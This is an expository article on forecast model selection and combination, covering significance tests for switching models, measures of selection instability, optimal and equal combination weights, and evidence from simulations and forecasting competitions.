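The argument for requiring a test is that validation errors are noisy, so a forecaster who follows every small lead will keep changing models for no good reason. In 2007 J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, objected that a test is the wrong basis for the choice when the forecaster has to issue some forecast anyway, and Kostenko and Hyndman have made the same argument. Keeping the current model because a new model's lead is not significant means using the one that did worse in validation. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection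 of Time-series Prediction Models*, add that forecasters need to choose the significance level that gives the most accurate forecasts, which may be far from 5%, rather than set it by convention as scientists do.

### What the requirement costs

In the earlier example, two models' expected losses differ by 2 per forecast, with a standard deviation of 10. If the challenger is the better model, it has the lower validation error 84% of the time with 25 independent forecasts. But it passes a two-sided 5% test only 17% of the time, because its true advantage is one standard error and the test requires an observed lead of 1.96 standard errors.

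The last two columns give the average loss per forecast compared with always using the better model.

| Forecasts | Challenger has lower error | Challenger is significantly better | Extra loss if the lower error decides | Extra loss if significance is required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 6% | 0.69 | 1.88 |
| 25 | 84% | 17% | 0.32 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 98% | 52% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 98% | 0.00 | 0.04 |

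The test does help if the challenger is really worse by 2. The challenger would still have the lower error on 25 forecasts 16% of the time, so choosing the model with the lower error would add 0.32 to the error on average. Requiring significance prevents 0.31 of that increase, but it adds 1.34 to the average error when the challenger is really better. If these are the only two cases, requiring significance improves the forecasts only when the challenger has less than a 19% chance of being the better model.

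### When to ask for more than a lower error

A forecaster may have good reasons to think a new model is probably worse than the current one. The current model may have forecast well for years, or most earlier alternatives may have failed to improve on it. Switching also takes time and money, because staff have to learn the new model and rebuild the systems that depend on the current one.

Both reasons can go into the decision directly. Suppose that before seeing the record, the forecaster expects the challenger's advantage to be $m$, with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and that switching costs $c$ per forecast in units of loss. The record then shows an average advantage $\bar d$ with standard error $s$. If everything is normally distributed, the best estimate of the true advantage is a weighted average of $\bar d$ and $m$, and it exceeds the cost of switching when

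$$\bar d> c+\frac{s^2}{\tau^2}\,(c-m).$$

Suppose $s=\tau=2$. If switching is free and the forecaster has no prior preference, any lead is enough to justify switching to the challenger. If switching costs 1 per forecast, the challenger needs a lead of 2, or one standard error. If the forecaster also expected beforehand that the challenger would be worse by 2, it needs a lead of 4. That is two standard errors, about what a 5% test requires, so the conventional test suits a forecaster who finds switching costly and already trusts the incumbent.

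With a long record, the test can be too lenient. As $s$ shrinks, the lead required by the formula approaches $c$, while the lead required for significance approaches zero. With 10,000 forecasts, the standard error is 0.1, so a lead of 0.3 is highly significant but too small to justify a switching cost of 1. The forecaster should test whether the advantage exceeds the switching cost rather than zero.

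The case for a test is also stronger with many challengers. Suppose ten challengers are all worse than the incumbent by one standard error, with independent loss differentials. The chance that at least one has a lower validation error than the incumbent is 82%, but the chance that at least one appears significantly better is only 1.5%. If the ten were as good as the incumbent, picking a lucky one would not reduce accuracy, although the forecaster would still have the work of switching. A forecaster who has time to wait could also compare the winner with the incumbent on new data.

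### Simulations with and without the test

Costantini and Kunst simulated series, chose between two models by their squared errors on the second half of each series, and forecast one more value. They then repeated this, but chose the more complex model only if it was also significantly better at the 5% level.

In their main design, the data followed

$$X_t=\phi X_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t-\theta\varepsilon_{t-1},$$

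where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The simple model left out $\theta$, the effect of the previous month's noise. It often forecast better even though $\theta$ was not zero, because estimating a small effect from 50 or 100 observations added more error than leaving it out.

A plain comparison of validation errors already protects against useless coefficients, since estimating them makes the larger model's forecasts worse. When the simple model was correct, the plain comparison chose the larger one only about 20% of the time. Similarly, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) selects a larger model with one extra coefficient if the estimate is more than $\sqrt2$ standard errors from zero, which happens about 16% of the time in large samples when the true coefficient is zero. Adding a 5% significance test makes the rule stricter.

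With 50 observations, the extra test improved forecasts when $\theta$ was zero or small and worsened them when $\theta$ was large. With 100 observations, the test helped mostly when $\theta$ was exactly zero. These results use bootstrapped critical values. Using normal critical values, which are wrong for nested models, or Giacomini and White's test kept the simple model far too often and gave considerably worse forecasts. Overall, AIC and the bootstrapped test did about equally well, and the plain comparison did slightly worse.

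The test did better in the second design, where the data came from a more complicated process and neither model was correct in most of the 48 settings. With 100 observations, requiring significance with normal critical values lowered the mean squared error in 34 settings and raised it in 10. The average error over all settings fell by about 0.5%. With 200 observations, it lowered the error in 25 settings and raised it in 12, but the increases were larger and the average error hardly changed.

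The test helped here because its default, a purely autoregressive model, was usually the better one. In one setting where the autoregressive model was clearly worse, choosing by plain comparison gave a mean squared error of 0.986 with 200 observations. Requiring significance raised this to 1.040, and using Giacomini and White's test raised it to 1.089.

Two more designs imitated economic data. For series like US output growth, with 100 observations, the test reduced how often the complex model was chosen from 303 to 58 times in 1,000, but the forecasts were equally good. The rule with the test was closer to the outcome 123 times and the rule without it 122 times. For series like UK inflation, the test lowered the mean squared error from 0.183 to 0.181 with 100 observations and from 0.191 to 0.183 with 200. Costantini and Kunst conclude that the test made these forecasts worse, which contradicts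 their own figures. Their broader conclusion, that adding a test does not systematically improve accuracy, fits the four designs. The test favors the default model, so it helps when the default is good.

### Results on 59 real series

In *4Cast Lab*, Gogas (2026) tested forecasting software that calls a model useful only if it passes a significance test. Gogas develops the software and ran it on 59 monthly series from the fourth M-competition. For each series, the software chose the best of ten models by cross-validation on the first 80% of the data, then compared that model with a benchmark on the rest, typically about 62 months. The benchmark was usually the last observed value. The table gives percentages of the 59 series.

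| Steps ahead | Selected model has lower error than the benchmark | Significantly lower | Lower, but not significantly | Significantly higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 44 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | 69 | 47 | 22 | 7 |
| 6 | 61 | 39 | 22 | 8 |
| 12 | 36 | 8 | 27 | 17 |

For one-step-ahead forecasts, a forecaster who required significance would have kept the benchmark for a quarter of the series, even though the selected model had the lower error. The experiment doesn't show whether that would have been a mistake, because it has no later data for comparing the two rules.

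Twelve steps ahead, the selected model had a lower error than the benchmark in only 36% of the series, so choosing the model with the lower error would have kept the benchmark for most of them even without a significance test. Forecasting the change in each series instead of its level also helped. The selected model then beat the benchmark in 86% of series one step ahead (51% significantly) and 41% twelve steps ahead (15% significantly).

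Gogas also ran simulations in which the right answer was known. When the series was a random walk, which no model can be expected to beat, the selected model had a lower error than the benchmark in 21% to 25% of data sets, but was significantly better in at most 1%. Requiring significance also reduced the rate at which the software recognised a useful model, from 81% to 36% when the predictors carried a strong signal and from 41% to 5% when the signal was weak. Each test used 60 months of data, which is more than many businesses have.

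Two models can tie on a significance test even when one had lower errors. For US unemployment, the software selected models whose errors were 9% to 35% higher than the benchmark's over about 15 years. None of the differences was significant, partly because the jump in April 2020 dominated the errors, so the software reported a tie at every horizon. Someone who has to forecast next month's unemployment should still prefer the benchmark, which is simpler and had the lower error.

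### Comparing forecasts or comparing models

Diebold says his test compares forecasts, not models, yet much of the later literature uses it to compare models that the researcher could fit to all the data. He also argues that splitting the data in that case wastes information, and that full-sample methods are simpler and more powerful.

For example, if two linear regressions are nested and the errors are normal, the best test is the ordinary F-test, which uses the residuals from the whole sample. AIC and BIC also use the whole sample. For a regression with 100 observations and five coefficients, AIC's penalty amounts to raising the mean squared error on the fitting data by 11% before comparing models, and BIC's to raising it by 26%. Holding out data doesn't always prevent overfitting, because a researcher can try several split dates and report the most favourable one. Diebold still considers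 out-of-sample comparisons useful for showing when a model forecasts well, for instance in recessions but not in expansions.

This argument is strongest when the relationships in the data stay the same. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, describes instabilities as widespread in economic series. If those relationships have changed, a good fit to the whole history may be weak evidence of accuracy next year, and errors on recent data are more relevant. Diebold acknowledges that comparing models under structural change is an open problem even for full-sample methods.

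Costantini and Kunst's simulations fit this division. AIC was among the best rules when one of the candidate models was correct. Neither candidate was correct in the design based on US output growth, and there, with 100 observations, the mean squared forecast error was 1.6% higher when AIC chose the model than when the plain validation comparison did.

### When the choice itself is unstable

Chen and Yang (2007), in *Time Series Models for Forecasting*, compare selecting a model by hypothesis tests with combining the models' forecasts. They argue that a 5% test often favours the null hypothesis too strongly for forecasting, and show that selecting models this way can be very unstable, which makes the forecasts more variable.

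In the earlier example with 100 forecasts, the challenger is better by two standard errors, so it has about an even chance of passing the test. Two forecasters who used the test on separate records of that length would make different choices about half the time. If they each chose the model with the lower error, they would differ only about 4% of the time. Unlike the test, which is least consistent when one model really is better, choosing the lower error is least consistent when the models are equally accurate and the choice matters least.

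Chen and Yang recommend measuring selection instability, which is how easily the chosen model changes when the data change slightly. They advise combining forecasts when instability is high. Choosing one model by a test can be at least as accurate as combining when instability is low. *Understanding the Literature on Model Selection and Model Combination* (Yang, 2008) lists bootstrap, perturbation and sequential measures of instability.

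Liu and Yang (2010), in *Combining models in longitudinal data analysis*, give a bootstrap version of the instability measure for data with repeated measurements of the same subjects. The analyst selects a model, uses it to simulate many new data sets, and repeats the whole selection on each one. The instability is the share of simulated data sets for which the procedure selects a different model. If it exceeds 50%, Liu and Yang would no longer trust the original selection to be the best model.

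A perturbation measure adds noise to the real data instead. Yuan and Yang (2003), in *Combining linear regression models*, introduced an index of this kind, called perturbation instability in estimation. The analyst adds random noise to the outcomes, with a standard deviation of $\rho$ times the model's estimated noise, and then selects and fits a model again. For a forecast $\hat Q$ and $M$ repetitions, the average change in Liu and Yang's version is

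$$I(\rho)=\frac1M\sum_{r=1}^{M}\left|\hat Q-\tilde Q_r(\rho)\right|,$$

where $\tilde Q_r(\rho)$ is the forecast from the $r$-th noisy data set. The analyst repeats this for values of $\rho$ from 0 to 1 and fits a straight line to the results. Its slope is the index, and a steep slope means that a little extra noise changes the forecast a lot. The slope here is in the units of the forecast, so it needs scaling before a fixed cut-off makes sense.

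Yuan and Yang found in simulations and real data that combining models gave better estimates than selecting one when selection was unstable. *Difference or not to difference an integrated time series?* (Yip, Lim and Duan, 2018) reports Yuan and Yang's rule of thumb for simple linear regression, which is to combine models when the instability index is above 0.5 and select one when it is below. That cut-off may not suit other kinds of model.

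A forecast can move because a different model is selected or because the coefficients are re-estimated. Liu and Yang separate these effects by repeating the calculation with the originally selected model held fixed. If a forecast moves by 12 units on average when the model is reselected each time and by 5 when it is fixed, selection adds 12/5 − 1 = 1.4 times as much instability as estimation alone. They suggest averaging when this figure is above 1, but warn that combining can do much worse than selecting when the best model is easy to identify.

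The shop can run rough versions of these checks on its twelve months of errors. If it redraws the months at random with replacement, the regression beats smoothing in about 35% of the redraws. Two equally good models would each win about 50%, so the choice is fairly unstable, and Liu and Yang's cut-off is therefore too lenient for a choice between only two models. If the shop instead drops the latest months one at a time, the choice looks stable, because smoothing is ahead at the end of every month from March onwards. The choice affects the shop's orders, since the two models forecast 106 and 117 units for January.

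## Why an average of models can beat the selected model

The average of the shop's smoothing and regression forecasts for January is 111.5 units, only half a unit below the actual 112. For any two forecast errors,

$$\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{2}-\frac{(e_1-e_2)^2}{4}.$$

In January the errors were +6 and −5, so the average's squared error is 30.5 − 30.25 = 0.25. The subtracted term can't be negative, so the average's squared error is never higher than the mean of the two models' squared errors, and the reduction grows as the forecasts get further apart. Under squared loss, averaging two models is therefore at least as good, in expectation, as tossing a coin to choose between them. Whether it also beats choosing by validation error depends on how similar the models' errors are and how often validation picks the better model.

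### The error variance of an average

Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. The errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$. If the first forecast has weight $w$ and the second $1-w$, the combined error has variance

$$V(w)=w^2\sigma_1^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2+2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2,$$

which for equal weights is

$$V(\tfrac12)=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{4}.$$

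If two unbiased models have root mean squared errors (RMSEs) of 10 and 12, the error variance of their average is $61+60\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. The average's RMSE is 7.8 if the errors are uncorrelated, 9.5 at a correlation of 0.5 and 10.7 at 0.9. The average beats the better model when the correlation is below 0.65.

In the shop's invented data, the errors of smoothing and the regression have a correlation of about 0.15. Averaging the two forecasts gives an RMSE of 6.3, against 8.3 for smoothing alone. The errors of real forecasts are usually more correlated than this. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, examined 1,229 pairs of forecasters of US output in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Most pairs had strongly correlated errors, and only one had a negative correlation.

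### Comparing the average with the model that validation picks

If validation picks the better model with probability $p$, and the choice is independent of future errors, the selected model's expected squared error in the example is $100p+144(1-p)$. At a correlation of 0.9, the average of the two models has an expected squared error of 115, which is lower than selection's when $p$ is below about 66%. At a correlation of 0.5, the average's expected squared error is 91, which is lower than the 100 from always selecting the better model.

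It may not take much data to get above 66%. If the errors are normal and independent from one forecast to the next, the chance of picking the better model by squared error has an exact formula:

$$p=P\!\left(t_n<\lambda\sqrt n\right),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2}{2\sigma_1\sigma_2\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},$$

where $t_n$ is a variable with a t distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom. The table uses twelve validation forecasts.

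| RMSEs of the two models | Error correlation | Chance of picking the better model | Expected squared error, selection | Expected squared error, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 12 | 0.5 | 76% | 110.5 | 91.0 |
| 10 and 12 | 0.9 | 91% | 103.8 | 115.0 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.9 | 77% | 104.9 | 104.8 |
| 10 and 10.5 | 0.9 | 65% | 103.6 | 99.8 |

When the models' errors are highly correlated, they cancel less in the average, and the better model is easier to identify. Both effects favor selection, which is clearly better in the second row. But the table makes selection look better than it is in practice, because real validation errors often overlap and last year's better model may not be better next year.

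### Larger pools, shared errors and bias

Now suppose there are $M$ unbiased forecasts, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is the sum of $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, divided by $M^2$:

$$\frac{M\sigma^2+M(M-1)r\sigma^2}{M^2}=\sigma^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right).$$

Adding models reduces only the second term. If each model has an RMSE of 10 and the correlation is 0.5, the average has an RMSE of 8.7 with two models, 7.7 with five and 7.4 with ten, and it cannot go below 7.1. At a correlation of 0.9, averaging ten models reduces the RMSE only to 9.5. Averaging two models gives half of the possible reduction in variance, and averaging five gives 80%.

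Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the models share. If a storm closes the road to the shop, every model forecasts too many sales, and so does their average. Elliott proves that if the rest of the models' errors have no strong common pattern, only the shared error matters in a very large pool of models, whether the forecaster uses equal weights or the best possible ones.

Averaging also doesn't remove bias unless the models' biases differ in direction. If every model is 5 units too low on average, the ensemble is too, and this bias adds 25 to its mean squared error. If one model is 5 units too low on average and another is 5 too high, averaging them removes the bias, but the forecaster could also have corrected each model separately.

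### The optimal weights of Bates and Granger

Equal weights ignore the fact that one model may be more accurate than another. Bates and Granger instead chose the weight that minimises $V(w)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2},\qquad V(w^*)=\frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

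For RMSEs of 10 and 12 and a correlation of 0.5, the better model gets a weight of 0.68. The combined forecast then has an RMSE of 9.3, only slightly below the 9.5 for equal weights.

At a correlation of 0.9, the better model gets a weight of 1.29 and the other −0.29, for an RMSE of 9.9. The second weight is negative because the weaker model exaggerates the errors that the two share. When the weaker model's forecast is the lower of the two, both are probably too low, so the best combination is higher than both. Both weights lie between 0 and 1 only when the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, *The forecast combination puzzle*), which is 0.83 here.

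With more than two forecasts, let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of the errors' variances and covariances, and $\iota$ a column of ones. The optimal weights and the resulting variance are

$$w^*=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\iota}{\iota'\Sigma^{-1}\iota},\qquad V(w^*)=\frac{1}{\iota'\Sigma^{-1}\iota}.$$

With optimal weights, the average has an error variance no higher than that of any single forecast in the pool. Equal weights are optimal when every row of the error covariance matrix $\Sigma$ has the same sum. This holds if all models are equally accurate and all pairs are equally correlated, but Elliott points out that many other patterns of correlation satisfy it too.

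### Why estimated weights often lose to equal ones

If the forecaster knew $\Sigma$, the optimal weights could not do worse than equal weights. In practice the forecaster has to estimate the optimal weights from past errors, and the estimated weights often do worse than equal weights. The economists James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to errors in estimating the weights from a limited record. Claeskens and colleagues derive the cost of those errors. If the estimated weight $\hat w$ is independent of the forecasts it will be used on, the combined forecast has error variance

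$$V(E\hat w)+\text{var}(\hat w)\,\text{var}(e_1-e_2).$$

The second term is the error variance added by estimating the weight. Equal weights avoid it, but their error variance exceeds the minimum by $(w^*-\tfrac12)^2\,\text{var}(e_1-e_2)$. An unbiased estimate of $w^*$ therefore beats equal weights only if its standard deviation is smaller than the distance between $w^*$ and ½.

In the example with a correlation of 0.5, that distance is 0.18. The usual regression estimate has a standard deviation of about $0.84/\sqrt n$, so the forecaster needs roughly two dozen independent past forecasts before estimating the weights works better than using equal ones. If the models' RMSEs were 10 and 10.5, the optimal weight would be 0.55 and the forecaster would need more than 300. When the models are closer in accuracy, unequal weights offer a smaller gain and take more forecasts to estimate well enough.

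The weights and forecasts usually come from the same data, so they are not independent. Claeskens and colleagues show that the combination can then be biased even if every forecast in it is unbiased.

They also simulated a series a million times and combined two forecasts of its next value, using 30 observations to estimate the weights. Compared with equal weights, the estimated optimal weights increased the error variance by 3% to 4% when the forecasts were equally accurate, and reduced it by up to 16% when one was much more accurate. Weights based only on each forecast's error variance, ignoring the correlation between the forecasts, were safer. They increased the error variance by about 1% at most in the first case and still reduced it by 14% in the second. Smith and Wallis also recommend ignoring the covariances when estimating weights. For RMSEs of 10 and 12, this gives weights of 0.59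 and 0.41.

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the potential gain from unequal weights is small, so Elliott and Liao (2025) measured that gain in *Combining Forecasts*. In favourable conditions, estimating weights for $m$ forecasts from $T$ observations raises the expected squared error by a fraction of about $(m-1)/T$, which is 6% for seven forecasts and 100 observations. Elliott and Liao drew many random correlation matrices for equally accurate forecasts with no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights. In nearly all of them, the best possible weights improved on equal weights by less than 6%. Even with 200 observations, estimating the weights added more error than the best possible weights would remove in about 90% of cases.

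Professional forecasts of US output roughly fit these assumptions, because the forecasters were similar in accuracy and made similar errors. Elliott and Liao formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had all made forecasts in more than 40 of the same quarters. On new data, equal weights beat estimated weights in about half of the groups.

They also looked for the pool in which equal weights do worst under the same restrictions. It contains a few forecasts with unrelated errors and many others that are near-copies of one another. The near-copies dominate the equal-weight average, and the best combination leaves them out and averages the few others equally. In one simulation with eight forecasts, six of them near-copies, equal weights gave a mean squared error of 1.73, of which 1.00 was unforecastable noise. Estimated weights gave 1.61, and averaging the subset with the lowest past error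 gave 1.53. When only one of the eight forecasts was redundant, equal weights did best, with an error of 1.16, compared with 1.21 for the subset and 1.23 for estimated weights.

Some of the puzzle may come from how researchers choose and report their comparisons. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2019) notes that published studies often start with pools that contain no very poor models, which favours equal weights. Researchers may also be more likely to emphasise results where a simple method surprisingly beats a complicated one.

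### Matching the best model or improving on it

Qian and colleagues argue that some of the disagreement about weights comes from confusing the goal of matching the best single model with the goal of beating it. When one model is already about as good as any combination, a forecaster who doesn't know in advance which model that is can only hope to match it. If the models instead have different weaknesses, a combination can beat them all.

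Suppose sales are the sum of one input and noise, each with variance 1. Ignoring errors in estimating the models' coefficients, a model that uses the input has a mean squared error of 1, and a model that always predicts average sales has 2. Their equal-weight average has 1.25. No combination can beat the first model because it already captures everything predictable.

Now suppose sales depend on two unrelated inputs plus noise, all with variance 1, and each model uses only one of the inputs. Both models have a mean squared error of 2 and their average has 1.5, so averaging gives a better forecast than even perfect selection. The best combination gives both models a weight of 1, because each forecasts a different part of the deviation from average sales. Its mean squared error is 1, the minimum possible, but requiring the weights to add up to 1 rules this combination out.

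Trying to improve on the best model requires more data than trying to match it. With $K$ forecasts and $T$ periods, aiming to match the best one adds error of order $\log(K)/T$. Aiming for the best weighted average adds error of order $K\log(1+T/K)/T$ when $T$ is above $K^2$. For ten models and 200 periods, these are 0.012 and 0.15. The second is about 13 times the first, but this ratio is only a rough guide because the formulas leave out constants.

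AFTER, a method Yang developed in 2004, aims to match the best model. It gives each forecast a weight that shrinks exponentially as its squared errors add up, so a clearly better model soon gets nearly all the weight. In Qian and colleagues' simulations, AFTER did well when one model was correct but lost to equal weights when each model used a different input. Regression weights did best in the second case if the inputs had strong effects. If the effects were weak, regression weights did worse than equal weights in both cases.

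Qian and colleagues then used AFTER again to combine the equal-weight average, the first AFTER forecast and the regression-weighted forecast. The result was nearly as accurate as the best of the three. A forecaster who doesn't know which goal is realistic can use this approach, although it still needs a record long enough to tell which of the three is most accurate.

The equal-weight average is also sensitive to which models are in the pool. In the example with two inputs, adding an exact copy of one model raises the average's mean squared error from 1.50 to 1.56. Adding a model that always predicts average sales raises it to 1.89. In simulations with similar additions, AFTER's accuracy hardly changed.

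### How much averaging can gain in nested regressions

Peng and Yang (2022), in *On improvability of model selection by model averaging*, compare the best possible average with the best possible selected model. They study nested regressions, in which the first model has one input, the second adds another, and so on. They remove the overlap between inputs so that each input has its own effect $\theta_j$ on the prediction. Estimating that effect from $n$ observations with noise variance $\sigma^2$ adds an error with variance $\sigma^2/n$, the noise level.

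Selection has to either include an effect, at a cost of $\sigma^2/n$, or leave it out, at a cost of $\theta_j^2$. An average can include part of it. If the models with one, two and three inputs have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then the first input is in all of them and counts fully, the second counts at 0.5 and the third at 0.2. For an effect that counts at $\gamma_j$, the risk, or expected squared error in estimating the predictable part of the outcome, is

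$$(1-\gamma_j)^2\theta_j^2+\gamma_j^2\frac{\sigma^2}{n},\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\quad \gamma_j=\frac{\theta_j^2}{\theta_j^2+\sigma^2/n}.$$

Let $s$ be the squared effect divided by the noise level. The risk, in units of the noise level, is $\min(s,1)$ for the best selection and $s/(1+s)$ for the best average.

| Squared effect relative to noise level | Risk, best selection | Risk, best average | Reduction |
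|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 10% |
| 1/4 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 20% |
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 10% |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1% |

Averaging helps most when including the effect adds exactly as much error as leaving it out. If the squared effect is nine times larger or smaller than at that point, averaging reduces the error by only 10%, because the best average then includes nearly all or nearly none of the effect, much as selection would.

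The total gain depends on how many effects are near the noise level. Peng and Yang found a substantial gain when the effects shrink slowly from one input to the next and a negligible one when they shrink fast. If the squared effects fall like $1/j^2$, for example, the formulas above give a reduction of about 21% in large samples. If each effect is a fixed fraction of the previous one, only a few are near the noise level at any given sample size, while the number of strong effects grows with the sample.

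*From Model Selection to Model Averaging* (Xu and Zhang, 2022) extends the comparison to inputs that enter in groups and to errors that are correlated or have unequal variances. How quickly the groups decline in importance again determines whether averaging is substantially better.

Real effects may not shrink at any regular rate. Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, drop that assumption and show that what matters is the share of selection's risk that comes from effects near the noise level. Suppose there are $k$ strong effects, $q$ effects exactly at the noise level, and many weak ones whose squares add up to $v$ times the noise level. In large samples, the best average reduces the risk by approximately

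$$\frac12\cdot\frac{q}{k+q+v}.$$

If there are equal numbers of strong and noise-level effects and the weak ones are negligible, the reduction is 25%. It approaches 50% if the noise-level effects account for nearly all the risk. Many weak effects can make the gain disappear, even if they matter a lot in total, because each is too small to be worth estimating and both methods mostly leave them out.

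These results assume that the strongest inputs enter first, which a forecaster can't ensure. Cui and Yang also cover inputs in any fixed order. If a weak input comes before a strong one, no nested model can include the strong input without the weak one, so the best average gives both the same weight. Suppose their squared effects are 0.2 and 5 times the noise level. With the strong input first, the best single model has a risk of 1.2 and the best average has a risk of 1.0, which is 17% lower. With the weak input first, the risks rise to 2.0 and 1.4, and averaging's advantage grows to 28%.

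### What the regression results leave out

All these comparisons assume the best selection and the best average, which both depend on true effects the forecaster doesn't know. In practice, estimating the weights adds error, as in the combination puzzle, and so does selecting a model from noisy data. Averaging can therefore gain more or less than the formulas suggest.

The risk also excludes the noise in the outcome, which no model can forecast. With 100 observations and ten effects at the noise level, the best selection has a risk of $0.10\sigma^2$ and the best average has a risk of $0.05\sigma^2$. Halving the risk in this case reduces the mean squared error for a new outcome by only 4.5%, from $1.10\sigma^2$ to $1.05\sigma^2$.

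Some pools contain models that aren't nested. For example, neither exponential smoothing nor a regression on prices contains the other, and their biases may cancel. The 50% limit doesn't apply to such models, and Peng and Yang note that averaging can then beat selection by an arbitrarily large margin. Le and Clarke (2022), in *Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction*, study a wider range of methods, including random forests and boosting, which combine many decision trees. They give conditions under which each combined forecast is at least as accurate as its components in large samples. The word "better" in the title overstates this result, which allows for a tie.

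### Averaging when conditions change

The theory for nested regressions also assumes that the relationship being estimated stays the same. In *Pooling of Forecasts*, Hendry and Clements (2002) suspect that averaging forecasts often works in economics because conditions change and every model is wrong in a different way.

In a simple version of their argument, the outcome is the sum of two unrelated inputs, $w$ and $z$, plus noise. One model uses only $w$ and the other only $z$. Just before the forecast, the mean of $z$ jumps by $\tau$. Leaving out the noise, which affects all forecasts equally, the expected squared errors are

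$$\underbrace{\sigma_z^2+\tau^2}_{\text{model with }w},\qquad \underbrace{\sigma_w^2}_{\text{model with }z},\qquad \underbrace{\tfrac14\left(\sigma_w^2+\sigma_z^2+\tau^2\right)}_{\text{average}}.$$

The average beats both models if neither model's error is more than three times the other's. Suppose $w$ has a variance of 2.25 and $z$ a variance of 1.

| Jump in the mean of $z$ | Model with $w$ | Model with $z$ | Average |
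|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 2.25 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 10.00 | 2.25 | 3.06 |

A forecaster who selects by past errors would choose the model with $w$, which becomes the worse one as soon as $z$ jumps. After a jump of 3, the model with $z$ forecasts better than the average of the two, but the earlier errors gave no reason to choose it. Hendry and Clements describe averaging as insurance against ending up with the worst forecast.

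Weights estimated before a break can go wrong for the same reason. In one of their simulations, the inputs had a correlation of 0.75 and the mean of $z$ jumped by two standard deviations. The two models had mean squared errors of 6.50 and 4.64. Averaging them with equal weights gave an error of 0.37, while Bates and Granger's weights, estimated on data from before the jump, gave 0.52. Averaging helped so much because the model with $z$ overreacted to the jump and the other model missed it, so their errors had opposite signs.

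With a correlation of −0.75, both models forecast too low after the jump, and their average had a mean squared error of 5.38, worse than the better model's 4.65. Averaging helps even less when the break is in the outcome itself, such as a sudden fall in demand that none of the inputs reflects, because all the models tend to err in the same direction.

Hendry and Clements also re-examined a data set from Bates and Granger's original paper, the output of British gas, electricity and water suppliers from 1948 to 1965. A straight-line trend had a total squared error of 263.3 over sixteen yearly forecasts, and an exponential trend had 84.4. A combination with a weight of 0.16 on the straight line had 78.8, although that weight was chosen with hindsight. Based on the yearly errors they print, an equal-weight average would have had about 110, well above the exponential trend alone.

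The combination helped because the straight line forecast too low and the exponential trend too high. Correcting the exponential trend for its past bias lowered its total to 77.0, and mixing in the corrected straight line then raised the total. Modelling the yearly changes instead of the level lowered the exponential model's total to 59.0, better than any combination of the two. A simple correction to the best model may therefore help more than averaging models with opposite biases, and is worth checking first.

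## Experiments that set ensembles against selected models

In *To combine or not to combine*, Hibon and Evgeniou (2005) compared single forecasting methods with combinations of them on the 3,003 series of the third M-competition. The best single methods and the best combinations, chosen in hindsight by their errors on the outcomes being forecast, were equally accurate on average across the series. Hibon and Evgeniou then chose from each group with a simple rule that doesn't need those outcomes. The combinations selected this way were significantly more accurate than the single methods selected this way, and their accuracy varied less.

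Hibon and Evgeniou conclude that combining forecasts is useful because it is less risky than choosing one method. Similarly, in the earlier example with RMSEs of 10 and 12 and an error correlation of 0.9, always picking the better model beat the average, but picking it less than about 66% of the time did not.

The tie in hindsight is slightly surprising, because a set of methods can form many more combinations than there are methods, so the combinations have more chances to include one that does well by luck. But the result comes from one competition's mostly statistical methods, and newer sets of methods may give different results.

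### Combinations in forecasting competitions

Combinations have done well in the M-competitions from the start. Wang and colleagues report that a simple average beat the individual models in the first contest, which had 1,001 series. A follow-up study in 1983 found that averages became more accurate and less variable as they included more methods. In the fourth contest, M4, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall for point forecasts. The winning entry in M5 used an equal-weight average of six LightGBM models to forecast each product's sales in each store.

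These placings are weak evidence about averaging itself. Entrants who average may also be better at building models, and a leaderboard doesn't show how they would have done with their best single model.

### Eleven models on fifty datasets

In *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025) compared ensembles with selected models, using a fixed pool of models. They used 50 datasets with about 90,000 series, from traffic readings every five minutes to quarterly figures. The pool had eleven models: three statistical ones (including seasonal naive and exponential smoothing), five neural networks, two models based on LightGBM, and the pretrained model Chronos-Bolt. They tested on the last stretch of each series, which was as long as the forecast horizon. They used the five stretches before it as validation windows and refitted the models for each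 window.

They compared 33 ways of turning the eleven forecasts into one, including selection. The simplest took the median or mean of the forecasts. Performance-based averages based each model's weight only on its own validation error. Greedy ensemble selection starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds whichever model most reduces the ensemble's validation error. It can add the same model many times, so a model added 60 times out of 100 has a weight of 0.6, and one never added has a weight of zero. Linear methods optimised the weights directly, and nonlinear methods trained a machine-learning model to predict the outcome from the forecasts.

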